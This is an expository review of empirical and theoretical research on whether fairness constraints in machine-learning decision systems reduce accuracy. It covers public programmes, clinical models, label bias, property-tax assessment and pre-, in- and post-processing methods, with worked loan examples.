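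Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in the mental health programme was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in the student programme reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. In an early check on one mental health cohort, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained, including the poor ones. Precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, or about 4 people on a list of 500.

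The word "negligible" in the paper's title is based partly on the p-values in the table. All four are far above 0.05, so the data are compatible with no loss of precision, but they may also be compatible with a loss that matters. For example, if the loss averaged half a point over five cohorts, with a standard deviation of two points between cohorts, the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 3. On a list of 10,000 students, a loss of 3 points means that 300 more places go to students who would have stayed in school anyway.

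Rodolfa and colleagues used ordinary t-tests, which cannot establish that a loss is below any particular limit. An equivalence test would provide stronger evidence. The researchers would set in advance the largest loss they considered negligible, say one point, and check whether the whole confidence interval lay within that limit. With only five to ten cohorts per programme, the interval would be narrow enough only if the loss hardly varied over time.

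The loss in these programmes was probably small. The consistency of the results is better evidence for this than the p-values. The estimated changes were small in all four settings, and in the mental health programme, precision stayed essentially the same when the researchers varied the length of the list. The exact size of the loss remains uncertain, particularly for the students.

### Losses that come from the method

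The same team then tried other ways of reducing disparities in the same four cases. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, found that most of them worked poorly:

- Removing the sensitive characteristic from the data narrowed the disparity in two cases, made no difference to housing inspections and slightly widened the disparity in mental health outreach.
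- Rebalancing the training data helped in some cases and failed in others, with no pattern that a developer could have predicted.
- Training a model under a limit on the gap in false negative rates helped slightly in three cases and made the student programme less fair. The limit applied at the model's own cut-off, which was much lower than the score needed to get onto a short list.
- Picking a fair model from the many they had trained removed the disparity in the crowdfunding case, but lost nearly half of the precision. In mental health outreach it gave up a lot of precision and still left one group's true positive rate 27% above the other's.

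Only the methods that set a separate threshold for each group consistently removed disparities, and they did so without appreciable loss of precision. On the same crowdfunding data, one method lost almost no precision and another lost nearly half. A large loss from a single method is therefore weak evidence about the Pareto frontier. However, Lamba and colleagues used their own earlier projects, so their results are not an independent replication.

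*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger comparison on public benchmarks. The study applied 17 bias mitigation methods to seven types of model on eight tasks, drawn from five datasets including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It ran each of the 938 combinations 50 times, and measured performance in 11 ways and fairness in four.

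Averaged over the 11 measures, performance fell significantly in 53% of combinations. The figure ranged from 42% to 66% depending on the measure, and was highest for accuracy in the narrow sense. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of combinations on average. In a separate count of individual runs, fairness and performance both got worse in 25%, so a developer who picks a method at random from this set has a real chance of losing accuracy without improving fairness.

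Performance losses varied greatly between methods. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, significantly reduced performance in 27% of cases. A method that rewrites people's records to hide their group caused a large drop in 89%, but it also improved fairness more often than any other method. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with a crude baseline that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. The baseline shrinks the gaps between groups by making the model worse for everyone. Reweighing either beat the baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, while the weakest method did so in 13%.

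Chen and colleagues counted how often performance dropped, which gives little information about the size of the drops. They called a drop large if it was at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point across random splits, a drop of 0.4 points counts as large. With 50 runs per combination, it would also be statistically significant. Rodolfa and colleagues had five to ten cohorts, so they could easily have missed a drop of about half a point that Chen and colleagues could have reported as a significant harm.

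The benchmarks also limit what the study can show about real decisions. One of the eight tasks compares men and women in German Credit, despite the flaw in how that dataset records sex. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed systems but could not find any with public code and data.

### Hospitals and clinics

Medical studies report losses more often. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on patient records from three US databases, the largest of which supplied records for about 8 million patients. The networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race and ethnicity, sex or age), the researchers added a penalty to the training objective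 for differences between the groups' risk scores, and raised it in ten steps.

One measure of performance was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Without a fairness penalty, the readmission model for Stanford's hospitals had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Fairness penalties almost always worsened several measures of performance within groups. In one case of levelling down, a strong penalty nearly eliminated the difference between age groups' scores but greatly reduced AUROC for every age group. In another case, the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women left the model further from equal opportunity than before.

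These results are consistent with the findings on group thresholds. A separate threshold for each group changes how many people the programme selects from that group but not their order within it, so each group's AUROC stays the same. The penalties, however, change the scores themselves. The strictest versions also push the groups' whole score distributions together, which would equalize the relevant rates at every possible threshold, but a hospital that uses a single threshold may not need that.

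Group thresholds can still reduce accuracy in medicine. *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* tested classifiers that assess patients' mental health remotely, and adjusted the classifiers' thresholds to bring them closer to equalized odds. Fairness improved for every demographic characteristic, but the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by a statistically significant 0.06 on average. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so it leaves less freedom in choosing the thresholds.

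Evidence from models in use is scarce. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) examined two models in the records system of New York City's public hospitals, one predicting urgent visits for asthma and the other predicting readmission. The asthma model's largest disparities were between racial and ethnic groups, and the readmission model's were between types of insurance. The team defined success as equal opportunity gaps below 5 percentage points, a loss of accuracy below 10% and a change of less than 20% in the number of alerts. Using a separate threshold for each group met all three conditions, but reclassifying patients whose scores were close to the threshold did not.

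This is encouraging for hospitals with few resources, because adjusting thresholds does not require retraining a model. But a limit of 10% is far looser than the one-point change that Rodolfa and colleagues reported. The result shows that the hospitals could narrow the gaps with a loss of accuracy they had agreed to accept, not that they could do so without any loss.

### Why the estimates differ

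Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that fairness reduces accuracy little when few people are selected, because people just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to have the problem as people just above it. In the loan example, suppose the bank can fund only 100 loans. There are 250 applicants with a 0.8 chance of repaying, 200 in A and 50 in B, and the bank chooses among them at random. On average, 80 loans go to A and 20 to B, so the bank lends to 21% of the repayers in A but only 8% of those in B. It can equalize the two rates by giving 60 loans to A and 40 to B. Everyone chosen still has a 0.8 chance of repaying, so the expected number of repaid loans stays the same.

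With 250 loans, the bank has no such spare candidates in B. To satisfy equal opportunity, it now has to refuse people in A with a 0.8 chance of repaying and lend to people in B with a 0.6 chance.

| Loans | Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Repayers reached in A | Repayers reached in B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest chance of repaying | 80 | 20 | 21% | 8% | 80% |
| 100 | Equal opportunity | 60 | 40 | 16% | 16% | 80% |
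| 250 | Highest chance of repaying | 200 | 50 | 53% | 20% | 80% |
| 250 | Equal opportunity | 141 | 109 | 38% | 38% | 75% |
| 250 | Demographic parity | 125 | 125 | 33% | 43% | 74% |

The loss in precision does not keep growing as the list gets longer. With 500 loans, equal opportunity lowers precision by 3.3 points, less than with 250. Rodolfa and colleagues have not confirmed their explanation either, since precision in the mental health programme did not suffer at any list length they tried. Still, the student programme selected about 3% of some 300,000 students a year, while the Broward rules detained 30% of defendants. A programme that selects such a small share of people is more likely to have good candidates left over in every group.

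The loss in accuracy also depends on the fairness requirement and the gap in base rates. Demographic parity gives the two groups in the table the same number of loans even though A has three repayers for every two in B. Equal opportunity gives A a larger share of the loans, so precision falls slightly less. The Broward results are similar. More Black than white defendants had high predicted risk, partly because more of them had prior arrests. Full parity overrides all of that difference, while parity among defendants with similar numbers of convictions leaves part of it in place. The estimated rise in violent crime is less than half as large under the second requirement.

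Differences between groups other than base rates also matter. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a model predicts much worse for one group than for others, because equalizing true positive rates then means accepting more false positives from that group. The gap in AUROC between Black and Asian patients in the Stanford readmission model suggests that medicine has many such cases.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring the loss in different units. When the number of places is fixed, the precision lost equals the share of people on the list who are replaced, multiplied by the difference in average risk between them and their replacements. Under demographic parity in Broward County, 17% of the list is replaced. If 10% of released defendants would commit a violent crime, as assumed above, the difference in risk is about 12 points, and precision falls by about 2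 points. In the four programmes that help people, the loss was under 1 point. Measured this way, the "large" and "negligible" losses are much closer than the two papers' conclusions imply.

The value of a point of precision depends on the decision. In Broward County it represents violent crimes and people jailed without good reason, while in Johnson County it represents 5 places in an outreach programme. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, from THIS Institute, a health research institute at Cambridge, proposes judging clinical models by their real-world benefit to each group. In medical statistics, net benefit is the number of true cases found minus the harm-weighted number of false alarms, divided by the number of patients. Up to a constant factor, this is the utility formula that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used for detention.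 Calculating it separately for each group would reveal levelling down, which the institute considers a common result of fairness methods in practice.

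## Can biased labels or missing data create a false trade-off?

Researchers normally measure accuracy against the outcomes recorded in a dataset, as Rodolfa and colleagues did when they found almost no loss of accuracy. If the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, a change that makes decisions more accurate can appear to make them less accurate.

Label bias is systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Selection bias arises when a dataset leaves out some kinds of people more than others, for example when it contains few of one group's successful borrowers. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticise researchers who cite label bias as a reason to build fairer models but then test those models on the same biased labels.

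### The loan example with wrong records

Suppose groups A and B are truly identical. Each has 500 applicants, 300 of whom would repay. The bank's records on A are correct, but its staff treated late payments in B more harshly and recorded a third of B's repayers as defaulters. Each band in B therefore appears to repay at two thirds of its true rate.

| True chance of repaying | Applicants in each group | Recorded rate in A | Recorded rate in B |
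|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A model trained on these records approves everyone with a recorded rate above 0.5, so it approves the top two bands in A but only the top band in B. The next table compares this rule with two others that approve the same share of each group.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
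|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 350 | 200 | 66.3% | 67% |
| Equal approval rates of 70% | 350 | 350 | 63.3% | 70% |
| Equal approval rates of 40% | 200 | 200 | 63.3% | 64% |

The first two rules differ only in how they treat the 150 people in B's second band. Of these, 90 would repay and 60 would default, so approving them adds 30 correct decisions and raises true accuracy by 3 points. In the records, 60 repaid and 90 defaulted, so approving them appears to lose 30 correct decisions and lower accuracy by 3 points.

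Equal approval rates do not guarantee this gain. The 40% rule, a case of levelling down, lowers true accuracy by 3 points. It has the same accuracy against the records as the 70% rule, so a developer who looks only at the records has no reason to prefer either.

The records could also be right. If B's applicants do repay at the lower rates, the unconstrained model is 66.3% accurate and either fair rule lowers accuracy by 3 points. The data would look the same in either case, so the bank needs evidence from elsewhere. It could check a random sample of recorded defaults against payment histories. If the records are wrong in the way described, 100 of the 300 recorded defaulters in B actually repaid, and a random sample of 60 of those 300 would contain about 20 errors. Ordinary data cleaning would probably miss such errors because it checks for missing or impossible values, and the wrong entries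 look normal.

### When a fairness requirement corrects the bias

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a fairness requirement leads a developer to the truly best rule despite biased data. They assumed that the best rule approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, with its errors spread evenly, so the groups have equal base rates. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and the best rule's error rate is η.

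The bias affects only B. Each repayer stays in the data with probability β₁ and each defaulter with probability β₀. Staff then mislabel each remaining repayer as a defaulter with probability ν. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the rule that looks most accurate among those satisfying equal opportunity is the truly best rule if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

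(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If the first condition fails, refusing everyone looks better than the best rule. If the second fails, approving everyone does.

The proof has two main steps. First, the bias removes or mislabels B's repayers at random, so those who remain are a representative sample. The best rule therefore approves the same share of them as before and still satisfies equal opportunity. Second, under equal opportunity, a bank that refuses everyone in B must also refuse everyone in A, and A's records are good enough to show how many correct decisions that would lose.

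When nobody is missing from the data, the second condition always holds and the first becomes

ν < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η))

Without a fairness requirement, the formula is the same but has no r in the denominator, so equal opportunity multiplies the amount of mislabelling the bank can tolerate by 1/r. Suppose the best rule is wrong 30% of the time. Unconstrained training starts to refuse everyone in B once staff mislabel more than 29% of B's repayers. With equal opportunity, the limit is 57% if B makes up half the applicants. If B makes up a quarter, the bank can recover the best rule however many repayers staff mislabel, as long as some correct labels remain.

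In the loan example, 40% of people in the second band default, so the limit for that band is exactly one third and the two fair rules tie. With slightly less mislabelling, the 70% rule would look more accurate.

Blum and Stangl's assumptions are narrow, since they rule out any real difference in base rates and treat everyone as equally hard to predict. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) relaxes the second assumption by letting the error rate vary between people up to a limit. It also proves a version of the result for any distribution of risk, provided the model can leave uncertain cases undecided. This version still requires the best rule to be fair on the cases it decides.

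### When the wrong requirement adds error

Other fairness requirements can exclude the most accurate rule. Under that rule in the loan example, the 70% rule, the bank approves 50% of A's recorded defaulters but 61% of B's, because some of B's recorded defaulters actually repaid. The rule therefore appears to violate equalized odds.

Demographic parity works as well as equal opportunity when the only problem is mislabelling, because wrong labels do not change how many people a rule approves. It fails when people are missing from the training data. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, half of the 500 people in each group would repay, and the bank can tell exactly who they are. Half of group B's repayers are missing from the training data, which leaves 125 repayers and 250 defaulters in that group. Without a fairness requirement, the bank would still learn a perfect rule.

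To satisfy demographic parity on this data with the fewest apparent errors, the bank approves half of B's 375 people, including a quarter of the defaulters. When it applies the same rule to all applicants, it approves 62.5% of B and 50% of A. Its true accuracy falls from 100% to about 94%, and it treats B more leniently than A. In the published version of their paper, Blum and Stangl add that requiring calibration on data with missing repayers can amplify the bias and do more harm than having no requirement.

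A developer who knew the type of bias could instead reweight the data, giving B's recorded repayers more weight until their share matched A's. Blum and Stangl show that this works for mislabelling or for missing repayers, but can fail when both types of bias occur together. Suppose 100 of 400 applicants in B would repay, staff mislabel half of them, and two thirds of the 300 defaulters are missing. The data then contain 200 people, of whom 50, or 25%, are labelled as repayers. This matches the true base rate, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the repayers have the wrong label.

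### Evidence from simulations

Most real datasets don't come with true labels, so Wick and colleagues created datasets whose true labels they knew. They generated some of the data and took the rest from COMPAS, where they treated the recorded outcomes as true and then added bias. They compared an ordinary classifier with three that aimed for demographic parity, and repeated each experiment ten times. They measured performance with a version of the F1 score.

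The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when scored against the biased labels, as in much earlier research. They did better when scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

These experiments assumed that the true labels were unrelated to group membership. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem to assume the conclusion, but point out that a random classifier is also fair by their measure, so fairness alone does not ensure accuracy. In one test, they dropped the assumption and used COMPAS data in which the two groups' outcomes really differed. In that test, fairness lowered performance when label bias was mild and raised it only when the bias was large enough. Whether the trade-off is false for a real dataset therefore depends on how large the label bias is compared with the true difference between groups.

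In a second experiment, they held label bias at 20% and gradually removed positive examples of the protected group from the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two of the fair classifiers, which enforced parity on the skewed training data, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, as the bank does in the example with missing repayers. Both kinds of error lowered performance. The third fair classifier enforced parity on a separate set of unlabelled people that was free of selection bias. It stayed close to parity and performed better than the ordinary classifier. To use this method, a developer needs a representative sample of the population, but the sample can be unlabelled.

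*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group affected equal opportunity considerably more than shrinking that group's share of the training data did.

Biased labels distort measures of fairness as well as accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that mark out regions of an image, and scored them by how much those regions overlapped with the labelled ones. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels. A developer who tried to close the gap using the corrupted labels could have made the real gap worse.

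### When the data are less informative about one group

A trade-off can arise even if every label is correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace it to features that distinguish positive from negative cases less well in one group. They call this property separability and measure it with a quantity from information theory called Chernoff information:

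C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ P₁(x)ᵘ, with u between 0 and 1

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among a group's negative and positive cases. If half of the group is positive, the best classifier's error rate is at most e⁻ᶜ, so a larger C lowers this limit. Dutta and colleagues prove that when C is the same for both groups, the most accurate rules also satisfy equal opportunity, at least by this approximate measure. When C differs, requiring equal opportunity makes the rule for at least one group less accurate than it could be.

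Their numerical example uses exam scores. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The resulting error rates are as follows.

| Group and rule | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error rate |
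|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, pass mark of 2 (most accurate) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, pass mark of 2.5 (most accurate) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, pass mark of 2 (equal opportunity) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Disadvantaged with a second test, most accurate rule | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Disadvantaged with a second test, equal opportunity | 2.3% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

With one exam, equal opportunity adds 2.4 points to the disadvantaged group's error rate. Adding a weak second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2, reduces the added error to 1.6 points. Dutta and colleagues prove that new features increase separability if and only if they contain information about the outcome that the existing features lack. A trade-off may still remain, as it does here, and a test that improved predictions more for the advantaged group could widen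 the gap between the groups.

Gathering more information also burdens the people who have to provide it. Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants for jobs or loans usually want the chance to show more of their strengths, and that an institution can ask everyone for the same information.

In the same example, if unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an "ideal" distribution always exists, and argue that researchers should measure accuracy against it. This is a weak reason to call the original trade-off false, because an ideal distribution exists whatever the real applicants are like, and they accept that there may be several. An employer that uses a pass mark of 2 today will still hire more unqualified people.

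Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, also object that equal Chernoff information does not guarantee equal true positive rates. They use a stricter definition, which requires the best rule to be exactly fair however false positives and false negatives are weighted, and search for the nearest distribution that meets it.

### Better data in property tax

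The largest test of better data as a remedy comes from property tax. Smith and colleagues collected data on 26 million single-family home sales between strangers from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties. Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyer does and rarely see the inside, so their estimates tend towards the local average. This overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

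Smith and colleagues derive an identity that links accuracy to fairness. Let s be the logarithm of a home's sale price and ŝ the logarithm of its assessed value. Their fairness measure b is the slope from a regression of ŝ − s on s. It is zero when assessments are proportional to prices and negative when they are regressive. For two models with the same average prediction,

b₂ − b₁ = [(Var ŝ₂ − Var ŝ₁) − (MSE₂ − MSE₁)] / (2 Var s)

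where Var is the variance and MSE is the mean squared error. A more accurate model is therefore also fairer unless the variance of its predictions falls by more than its error does.

The identity helps explain why joint gains are so common in this field. If a model is well fitted, so that homes it values at ŝ sell for ŝ on average, the formula for b simplifies to −MSE/Var s, and fairness and accuracy always improve together. A model that explains 80% of the variation in log prices has b = −0.2, so a home worth twice as much as another is assessed at a share of its value about 13% lower. At 90%, the difference is about 7%. Demographic parity has no such link with accuracy, since even a perfect model violates it when base rates differ.

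In practice, accuracy and fairness improved together in almost every county where both changed significantly, whether the added information was about the property or the neighbourhood. For these tests, Smith and colleagues used percentage error and a different measure of regressivity. They trained each model on past sales and tested it on the most recent year.

The neighbourhood data came from the Census and covered measures such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. Adding these data still lowered assessments on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

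Property assessment appeals can make assessments more accurate on average but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $120,000, and two $400,000 homes are assessed at $440,000 and $360,000. The owner of the home assessed at $440,000 appeals and gets the assessment cut to $400,000. Correcting this real error lowers the average error from 13.3% to 10%, but it also raises the cheap home's share of the total assessed value from 13.0% to 13.6%, further above its fair share of 11.1%.

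The sale prices may be biased labels. Smith and colleagues cite research which found that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that matches sale prices will reproduce any such undervaluation. Smith and colleagues argue that matching sale prices would still make the tax fairer, because owners in these neighbourhoods currently pay too much even relative to those low prices.

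In the Census comparison, 1,381 of 1,619 counties had no significant change in both measures, so most saw no clear joint gain. Smith and colleagues also excluded 17 states that cap increases in assessments. The baselines were weak, so the results do not rule out a trade-off in a county with excellent data.

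## Does the cost depend on where in the pipeline fairness is enforced?

On tabular data, the stage at which a developer enforces fairness seems to matter less than the quality of the model's risk scores and whether the decision-maker is allowed to consider a person's group. Some experiments that seemed to favour one stage compared models that differed in quality from the start or met the fairness requirement to different degrees. The standard methods for the three stages are also more similar than they appear.

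### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described a pre-processing method called reweighing. It keeps every record and every label, but gives some records more influence on training than others. The weight of a record from group s with outcome c is

W(s, c) = (number in group s × number with outcome c) / (total number × number in group s with outcome c)

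The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the number of records with that combination that the dataset would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it actually contains. In Kamiran and Calders' example, five men and five women apply for a job, and the employer accepts four of the men and two of the women.

| Applicants | Actual number | Number if sex and outcome were unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
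|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex are accepted, and the developer trains an ordinary model on this data. If the training algorithm cannot handle weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others to match the weights. Kamiran and Calders also tested a more intrusive method they call massaging, which changes the labels of borderline cases. Here it would relabel one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected.

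Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions. In the original loan example, where 300 of 500 people in A and 200 of 500 in B would repay, reweighing gives a weight of 0.83 to A's repayers and B's defaulters, and 1.25 to A's defaulters and B's repayers. If the model can see each applicant's group, it now predicts a 0.5 chance of repayment for people in A whose actual chance is 0.6 and people in B whose actual chance is 0.4. The weights have therefore moved the thresholds to 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the same thresholds that the demographic parity formula gave earlier.

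If the band is the model's only input, the bank makes the same decisions as before, because the 0.6 band still contains more weighted repayers than weighted defaulters (150 against 108) and the 0.4 band still contains fewer. The 40-point gap in approval rates therefore remains.

### Changing the training objective

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced exponentiated gradient reduction, a widely used in-processing method. It turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training tasks in which the penalty for a decision depends on the person's group.

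Without a fairness requirement, every wrong decision costs 1. To enforce demographic parity, the method adds a charge δ for approving someone from the group with too many approvals, and gives a discount for approving someone from the other group. The charge and the discount, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, must cancel out. The bank would proceed as follows:

1. Train a model with no charge. It approves 70% of A and 30% of B.
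2. Measure the gap and raise the charge on approvals in A. The method accumulates the violations from all rounds so far and passes the total through an exponential function, hence the name.
3. Train a new model with the new costs, and repeat.
4. Stop when neither a different model nor different charges would improve the result by more than a chosen tolerance. For each new applicant, pick one of the trained models at random and follow its decision.

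Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game between one player who chooses models and another who sets charges. In the loan example, the expected cost of approving someone in A with repayment probability p is 1 − p + δ, and the expected cost of refusing them is p. The model therefore approves people in A when p is above (1 + δ)/2, and people in B when p is above (1 − δ)/2. When δ is just under 0.2, it approves 350 people in A and 150 in B. When δ is just over 0.2, it approves 200 in A and 300 in B. Neither model satisfies parity, but using the first for a third of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average of 250 approvals in each group. Accuracy is then 66%, the same as with the best group thresholds.

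The method works with any type of model that can handle weighted examples, and with many definitions of fairness, though not with calibration. Its guarantee for new data is weaker for smaller groups. For most types of model, the possible error in meeting the fairness requirement shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times as large for a group with a hundredth as many people.

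It also has practical drawbacks. Two identical applicants can receive different decisions, because the method picks a model at random. The developer must also keep all the intermediate models, which *FIFA* (2022) calls less feasible when the models are very large. A grid search avoids both problems by training one model at each of a range of penalties for unfairness and keeping the best. Demographic parity with two groups requires searching over only one number, but equalized odds with the four groups that Agarwal and colleagues formed from sex and race in the Adult data would require searching over six.

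### Setting a threshold for each group

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues does not change the trained model. For each group, the developer calculates the true positive rate and false positive rate at every possible threshold, and these pairs of rates form the group's ROC curve. To satisfy equal opportunity, the developer sets each group's threshold so that all groups have the same true positive rate, choosing the rate that minimizes the total loss from errors.

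Equalized odds is harder to meet because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups, and the groups' ROC curves may not cross at any useful point. If they don't, the developer can use two thresholds in one group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving people in between at random with a set probability.

The developer needs past scores, outcomes and group memberships to find the thresholds. The bank then needs only each new applicant's score and group to apply them, so the method works even when an outside company supplies the scores and keeps its model secret.

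| Method | What it changes | When the group must be known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Influence of each training record | Training | One model |
| Exponentiated gradient | Cost of each decision during training | Training | A random mix of models |
| Group thresholds | Cut-off applied to the score | Setting the thresholds and every later decision | One model with several cut-offs |

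Knowing the applicant's group at decision time can make a fair rule much more accurate. In the loan example, 80% of the applicants in the 0.8 band come from A, 60% of those in the 0.6 band, and so on, so the band predicts the group exactly as well as it predicts repayment. If the bank may use only the band, any rule with equal approval rates is right just 50% of the time. If it can also use the group, it can equalize approval rates and be right 66% of the time. The example is extreme, but it shows why a developer who cannot use the group at decision time, perhaps because the law forbids it, may face a much larger trade-off at whatever stage fairness is enforced.

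*CAFP* (2026) offers a post-processing method that needs no group labels for new cases. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected characteristic, and averages the two predictions. This removes the direct effect of that characteristic on the score, but not a gap that comes from other facts. The bank's bands mean the same for both groups, so averaging would leave its 40-point gap unchanged.

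### Eleven thousand models

Agarwal and colleagues compared their exponentiated gradient method with reweighing, relabelling and group thresholds on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, bar exam records of law students, and a Dutch census. All the methods had access to the protected characteristic. Reweighing gave models on the Pareto frontier, but they often still had large disparities, as the loan example would suggest. Relabelling often gave models that were not on the frontier. Group thresholds removed the disparities, but sometimes had higher error than exponentiated gradient at a statistically indistinguishable level of fairness. This looked like a reason to enforce fairness during training.

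Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that conclusion on a much larger scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used four ordinary types of model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They also used five fairness methods. Two change the data, either by learning a new representation of each record or by removing correlations with the group. The other three change the training: exponentiated gradient, its grid-search version, and FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness limits. Some methods work only with certain models, so there were 16 pairings of a model with a fairness method and 4 unconstrained models, 20 in all.

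Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 methods with 50 random combinations of settings on 11 tasks, for a total of 11,000 models. They ran each of the five prediction problems in folktables twice, once with four racial groups and once with only Black and white people, which gave ten tasks. The folktables datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows before they were restricted to two groups. The eleventh task was to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year, using about 49,000 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey.

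On each task, they picked the single model with the most accurate underlying scores, ignoring fairness. They then computed the best group thresholds for that model at every permitted gap in error rates, in steps of one percentage point, and measured the results on held-out data. In all 11 tasks, the model with these thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of equalized odds, within 95% confidence intervals.

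#### What unprocessing does

The study corrects two errors in earlier comparisons. One is comparing methods that meet the fairness requirement to different degrees. Researchers usually set group thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while most other methods leave a small gap, which allows higher accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. Allowing a gap may also make the coin tosses unnecessary, as in one of their examples with a permitted gap of 5 points.

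The other error is comparing methods built on models of different quality. To correct it, Cruz and Hardt keep the scores of a model trained to be fair and choose new group thresholds for accuracy alone. They call this unprocessing because it undoes the fairness adjustment and reveals how accurate the underlying scores are.

The loan example, this time with demographic parity, shows how the two errors can mislead. With exact parity, the bank's thresholds are right 66% of the time. Suppose a rival method is right 68% of the time but leaves a gap of 10 points. One point of its 2-point advantage comes from the looser requirement, because the bank's thresholds would be right 67% of the time with the same gap. Suppose also that, after unprocessing, the rival's scores are right 71% of the time, against 70% for the bank's. If narrowing the gap to 10 points lowers accuracy equally for both, the other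 point comes from the rival's better scores, since group thresholds on those scores would also be right 68% of the time.

Despite Cruz and Hardt's result, fairness methods can still help by producing better scores. For each task, Cruz and Hardt chose the most accurate scores from all 1,000 models, including those trained with fairness methods. In the four-group experiments, an unconstrained gradient boosting model won on income and health insurance. On commuting and employment, the winner was trained on data from which correlations with race had been removed, and on moving house it came from the grid search. Fairness methods may have won on these three tasks because some of them use far more computing power. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, whereas solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

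### How far the result reaches

Hardt and colleagues' bound implies that group thresholds lose little accuracy under equalized odds when the scores are close to the true risks, and gradient boosting probably gets close on large tabular datasets. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing is not optimal, though they found none among their 11,000 models. The medical survey is their weakest evidence because it is small and its confidence intervals are wide. Their study also tests only five fairness methods, chosen partly because they had usable software, and includes no image or text data. It does not cover cases in which the decision-maker does not know people's groups.

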